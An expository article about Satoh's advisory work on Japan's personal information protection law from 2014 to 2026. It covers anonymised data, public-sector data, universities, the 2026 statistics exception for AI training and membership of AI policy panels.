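The PPC came from the panel's wider plan. Previously, each ministry supervised its own industries. Hisamichi Okamura, a lawyer and visiting professor at NII, told Satoh in 2014 that a single mobile phone could fall under the guidelines of three ministries and agencies, one each for telephone service, electronic payments and train tickets. The law gave these supervisory powers to the PPC, which it created by expanding the body that supervised Japan's national identity numbers. Satoh welcomed having one place for complaints but expected the PPC to need the ministries' help because its staff and budget were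 small.

The law also required consent for collecting sensitive information such as medical history, ended an exemption for businesses with data on 5,000 people or fewer, and let people go to court to see their data, which met part of Nakagawa's request. After a large leak of customer data from the education company Benesse, the government hurriedly added a duty to record data transfers between companies. Satoh noted that nobody had worked out how computer systems that exchange data very often would keep these records.

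In February 2017 the PPC's secretariat and an NII working group each published a report on anonymously processed information. The NII report covered practical problems such as making temporary numbers with a keyed hash function, which scrambles an identifier using a secret key, and the risk that row order might reveal people's identities.

### Sensors in the home

Soon after the law passed, Satoh gave a talk to engineers who build connected devices. Like his museum guide, these devices use sensors to record what people do, though he did not cite his sensor research as a reason for his appointment. In *個人情報保護法改正とIoT* ("The APPI amendment and the Internet of Things"), he went through household devices one by one. Electricity, gas and water meters show when people are active, and a door lock shows when they are out. A washing machine that records the type of detergent gives a clue to what they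 wear.

Combining data from different devices can reveal things that no single device shows. In 2002 a city water department and a gas company began a trial of reading their meters remotely in 100 houses and 60 flats, but stopped almost at once because of privacy concerns. If a household uses water and gas at the same time, someone is probably running a bath.

It can also be hard to say who is responsible for such data. Privacy rules usually deal with the person and one company, but in his 2014 lecture Satoh described a sensor system with seven parties: the person observed, the owner of the place, the owner of the sensor, the owner of the database, the owner and the user of the computer that analyses the data, and whoever receives the results.

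Satoh wanted engineers to consider such problems before a product went on sale. His example in the 2016 article was Google's wearable camera, which could film passers-by. Google decided not to sell it to the general public after privacy complaints. He argued that Google should have written rules for its users while it was developing the camera and, if those were not enough, proposed laws to governments.

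## Advice on public-sector data, later privacy law and AI

The 2015 amendment covered private businesses. Ministries and other public bodies worked under separate data protection laws, and the government also wanted them to offer anonymised data to companies. To prepare the rules, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened a study group on personal data held by government bodies. Satoh was an ordinary member. He attended the group's 14th meeting on 27 May 2015, according to the ministry's minutes, and submitted a written opinion to the 16th in March 2016.

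### Data that people have to give the state

Shoppers can keep a supermarket from recording their purchases by leaving their loyalty cards at home, but they must tell the tax office what they earn. The study group had discussed this difference before the May 2015 meeting.

The public-sector laws also defined personal information more broadly than the APPI, because they omitted the word "easily" from the test of whether data could be matched with other information. The same processed table might therefore be personal information when held by a ministry but not when held by a company.

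Satoh told the meeting that this left a choice between two kinds of list. If the law treated anonymised data as no longer personal, it would need a list of data that agencies must never release. If the law still treated the data as personal, existing restrictions would apply, and it would need a list of what agencies could release. He thought the public would find the second approach easier to understand, while businesses would prefer the first. When the chair pressed him, he leaned towards the second because it fitted existing law better.

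Satoh had also mentioned the public's trust that official bodies handle data properly. Shimoi, a scholar of administrative law, replied that such a law should aim to control officials. He preferred that it list forbidden releases and let agencies decide the rest. Matsumura, another member, doubted that a statute could sort data in this way. He suggested that even releasing tax records might be acceptable if an agency released only an anonymised sample.

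By March 2016 the government had a bill, and Satoh's *意見書* ("Written opinion", 2016) made 12 points about it. The first concerned data that people are compelled to provide. People have some choice about giving data to a company, he argued, but the state can require them to hand it over. He therefore wanted the bill to say explicitly that agencies could not use data collected under such powers to make anonymised data for others without consent. He guessed that officials meant to exclude this data through a general exception for releases that might disrupt an agency's work. But that left the decision to the agency, and he thought people would remain uneasy. Less official discretion would also help Japan obtain a European Union ruling that its data protection was adequate, which would make it easier to transfer personal data from Europe.

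Several of the other points would have made the scheme more useful to business. The bill borrowed the private sector's processing standards, which Satoh thought would leave very little to release. A welfare office, for example, might have some records with names, some with a case number it can look up in its own list, and some it could link to a person only with another agency's files. The private-sector standards covered the first two kinds but not the third. Because the line between the second and third was vague, Satoh expected cautious officials to leave out both. Only the records with names would remain, and they would contain little of value once the office had deleted the identifying parts. He wanted separate standards for public bodies, processing tailored to the recipient's purpose and a deadline for answering companies' proposals.

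He also wanted stronger checks on what happened afterwards:

- Agencies should publish the names of recipients or report them to the PPC.
- The ban on re-identifying people should apply to agencies as well as companies.
- Contracts should limit how much data one recipient could collect, because several anonymised datasets together make people easier to identify.
- The PPC should have nearly the same powers over agencies as over companies, and the government should consider letting it supervise all their personal data in future.

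Satoh also asked how Japan would catch a foreign recipient that used the data to identify people. He doubted that foreign authorities would help, because no other country had this category of data.

Lastly, Satoh feared that the law might exempt the original records behind anonymised data from freedom of information requests. An agency could then ask a friendly company to request anonymised data made from embarrassing records. The agency would delete the embarrassing part during processing and refuse to disclose the originals because they were now source material.

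Parliament amended the public-sector laws in May 2016 without the explicit exclusion Satoh had proposed for data that people were compelled to supply. An agency could use a file if it appeared in the public register of files, if a disclosure request would lead the agency to release at least part of it or consult the people concerned, and if the processing would not disrupt the agency's work. These tests exclude many sensitive files, but a file can pass them even if people had no choice about supplying the data.

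A further amendment in 2021 largely addressed two of his other concerns by merging the public-sector laws into the APPI. Satoh explained in *NII Today* that September that the merged law used the private sector's definition of personal information throughout and put the PPC in charge of the whole system. Anonymised public data was still not easy to use, however. In 2025, when the PPC collected comments for its next review, one commenter complained of high hurdles to using it.

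### Advice to companies and universities

By 2021 Satoh had also chaired a group on corporate privacy governance under METI and the communications ministry. In a guidebook published in August 2020, the group asked companies to put someone in charge of privacy, give that person staff and money, and consider an outside committee. Satoh told *NII Today* that the APPI protected less than European or Californian law, so companies had to decide for themselves what else to protect. Miwako Doi, a member of the same round table and an auditor at a national communications research institute, doubted that many companies would keep up, because they were already struggling with other new duties.

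The 2021 amendment raised similar questions for universities. Until then, private universities had been exempt from the APPI's duties when they used personal information for academic research, while national universities came under a separate law. The amendment put both under largely the same rules. Private universities now had to keep research data secure and answer people's requests to see their data. In some cases, researchers still did not need consent to collect sensitive information, use data for a new purpose or share it, unless doing so would unjustly harm someone's rights or interests.

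Satoh said he had argued for this last condition as a member of a government panel on the amendment, telling the panel that academic freedom deserved respect but did not justify everything done in the name of research. According to the magazine, he has taken part in nearly all the main working groups on the law since 2015. Satoh said that nobody else, including the legal scholars, had done so.

Satoh advised universities to write and publish their own rules by April 2022, when most of the changes for them took effect, and then to check that researchers followed them. The PPC would normally respect a university's rules and step in only if the university threatened people's rights. Satoh warned that those rights could be interpreted as covering only harm for which a court would award damages, or as including constitutional rights too. He wanted universities to limit how researchers used private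 information rather than avoid it altogether, because avoiding it would make much research impossible.

He drew on about six years of reviewing research ethics at NII. Colleagues had strongly resisted limits on their data, and some had resented him for imposing them. He concluded that researchers could not police one another indefinitely. Japanese institutions also tended to examine a project before it began and give it little attention afterwards. One remedy was for funders to set conditions, as some had done in genome research, where a few per cent of the budget went on ethics and data protection. In his view, researchers who resisted were forgetting that the law made exceptions for them because the public trusted them and expected useful results. They could lose those exceptions if they lost that trust.

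From 2022 to 2024 Satoh took part in Kawaguchi's project to build infrastructure for academic use of administrative data. NII's grants database lists local-government data, individual-level records and the protection of personal information among the project's keywords. Such records can include data that people had to supply, so the project raised a problem similar to the one in Satoh's 2016 opinion. That opinion, however, dealt with agencies passing data to companies for a fee, not with academic use.

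### The review of 2023–2026

The PPC reviews the APPI about every three years and began the next review in November 2023. Its secretariat interviewed 11 experts, including Satoh. He was also one of eight experts who, along with 22 organisations, had submitted views by 16 April 2025. The PPC published a summary that grouped the comments by subject without saying who made them, so Satoh's cannot be identified.

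The biggest dispute was over consent. On 5 February 2025, the PPC proposed letting companies share personal data without consent if the recipient would use it only to produce statistics or similar general results. The proposal covered some AI development. The PPC reasoned that a table of averages, or a model that has learned general patterns, no longer corresponds to any particular person and so is unlikely to harm anyone.

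Hiromitsu Takagi, another of the eight experts, had made a more radical case that January. Takagi works at AIST, whose researchers had criticised Satoh's working group in 2014. In *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* ("How the APPI obstructs data use, and how to remove the obstacles", 2025), he argued that data protection law exists mainly to stop organisations from making unfair decisions about people. His example was a lender that infers a customer's favourite kind of music from their listening history and uses it to set their credit limit. The decision would be unfair even if fans of one genre repaid their loans more often, because musical taste has no logical connection with creditworthiness.

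On this view, consent to sharing is only a means of preventing bad decisions. It adds little if the law guarantees that a recipient will compile statistics and make no decisions about the individuals. Takagi therefore called Japan's general requirement of consent for sharing excessive. He still wanted legal control over data from which a company had only removed the names, because such data could otherwise be used to treat people differently.

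Some commenters rejected the proposal itself. One objected that doctors handle medical records strictly even when treating patients, yet the plan could let companies receive the same records with names attached. The commenter asked who would check that the results really were statistics, and warned that patients might stop trusting their doctors. Another said that the government should keep the existing consent rules for its own records because it compels people to provide them. This resembles Satoh's 2016 argument, but anyone on the list could have written it.

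AI training raised further problems. One comment was that developers may be unable to remove every trace of personal data from a trained model. A legal requirement to strictly anonymise the data first might reduce what the model learns. Another comment was that a company could claim to be developing AI while building a searchable database of named customers, using a system that retrieves stored documents to answer questions.

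Business groups broadly wanted to use data more easily without new burdens. Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, asked the PPC in April 2025 to avoid excessive duties and keep talking to industry. JANE wanted a careful study of the effects before any rules were tightened. Several other comments said looser consent rules should come with tougher penalties, because a company that misused data for "statistics" could harm many people at once.

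### What parliament enacted in July 2026

The PPC settled its policy on 9 January 2026, the Cabinet approved a bill on 7 April, and parliament passed it on 10 July. Masayuki Watanabe of the Miyake law firm described the new law in *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* ("APPI News No. 22", 2026). Most of it will take effect by 16 July 2028.

The new exception for statistics went further than many people had expected. A company may collect sensitive information without consent only if the information is already public. But it may share non-public information for statistical purposes, and the government confirmed that this includes medical histories with names and addresses. Opposition members of the upper house tried to exclude sensitive information from the exception but lost the vote.

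The exception takes a different approach from the anonymised data that Satoh's working group had helped to create:

| | Anonymously processed information (2015) | Exception for statistics (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to sharing | Not needed | Not needed |
| Processing before sharing | Required, to PPC standards | No general requirement, but the supplier must remove names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete |
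| What the public learns | The types of information | The names of supplier and recipient, and the planned analysis |
| What the recipient may do | Use it for any lawful purpose, without identifying anyone | Carry out only the published analysis |
| Passing it on | Allowed, with notice of its status | Generally forbidden |

The working group had accepted imperfect anonymisation because the law would bind the recipient. The 2026 exception relies on the recipient even more. The recipient is also named publicly, as Satoh had wanted for anonymised data. This is an improvement, but it does not show how the company handles the data, and a leak of named medical records would do far more damage than a leak of well-anonymised ones. The government said it would use PPC rules and guidelines to encourage companies to remove names or apply other privacy technology first. People's protection will depend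 heavily on those rules.

For AI, the exception depends on whether the output relates to a particular person. Training a general model on a large body of text can qualify, but scoring individual job applicants or predicting a named person's illnesses cannot. Watanabe thought that adjusting a model to one person's habits, or putting someone's data into a prompt to get an answer about them, could also fall outside the exception. A company that obtains data for training and then sells it unprocessed may have to pay a surcharge.

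Surcharges, which are new to the APPI, take away what a company earned from certain violations. They apply only if the case involves more than 1,000 people, the harm is not minor and the company failed to take proper care. A company that relies on a business partner's word without checking may be liable. Poor security does not lead to a surcharge, and parliament left out the group lawsuits that consumer organisations had wanted. The government called this a small start and promised to review it after three years. Those who had accepted looser consent rules in return for strong remedies therefore got only some of those remedies.

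The amendment also loosened other consent requirements. A hotel booking site, for instance, can pass a guest's details to the hotel without consent because the guest plainly expects it. But the amendment tightened the rules for face recognition data. Companies must tell people about its use, and people can generally ask a company to stop even if it has broken no rule.

The 2026 law also creates a category for information that someone can use to reach a person, including phone numbers, email addresses and online identifiers, even if it does not reveal who the person is. This partly fills the gap left when the 2015 law dropped quasi-personal information. Companies may not obtain such information by deception or use it in ways that encourage illegal or improper acts, but most of the APPI's other duties do not apply to it. Detailed rules on profiling remain a subject for the next review.

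### AI panels

Satoh's documented advice relates to AI mainly through data law, which governs what data developers can use to train models and what they can infer about people. In *NII Today*, he referred readers to a 2021 book on medical AI for more detail on the rules for research data.

Satoh does not appear on the main rosters for AI policy. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired the Cabinet Office's AI study group, which met from 2024 and laid the groundwork for Japan's 2025 AI law. The group had no member from NII. Satoh was also not on the communications ministry's AI council or its AI governance group in November 2025. The governance group's roster of 7 August 2026 again included an NII professor, but it was Hideaki Takeda, who works on the principles of informatics.

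Some people worked in both fields. Fumio Shimpo and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, two of the eight experts in the APPI review, sat on the ministry's AI council. Hiroshi Nakagawa, who had praised and criticised the 2013 anonymisation report, was a member of the governance group.
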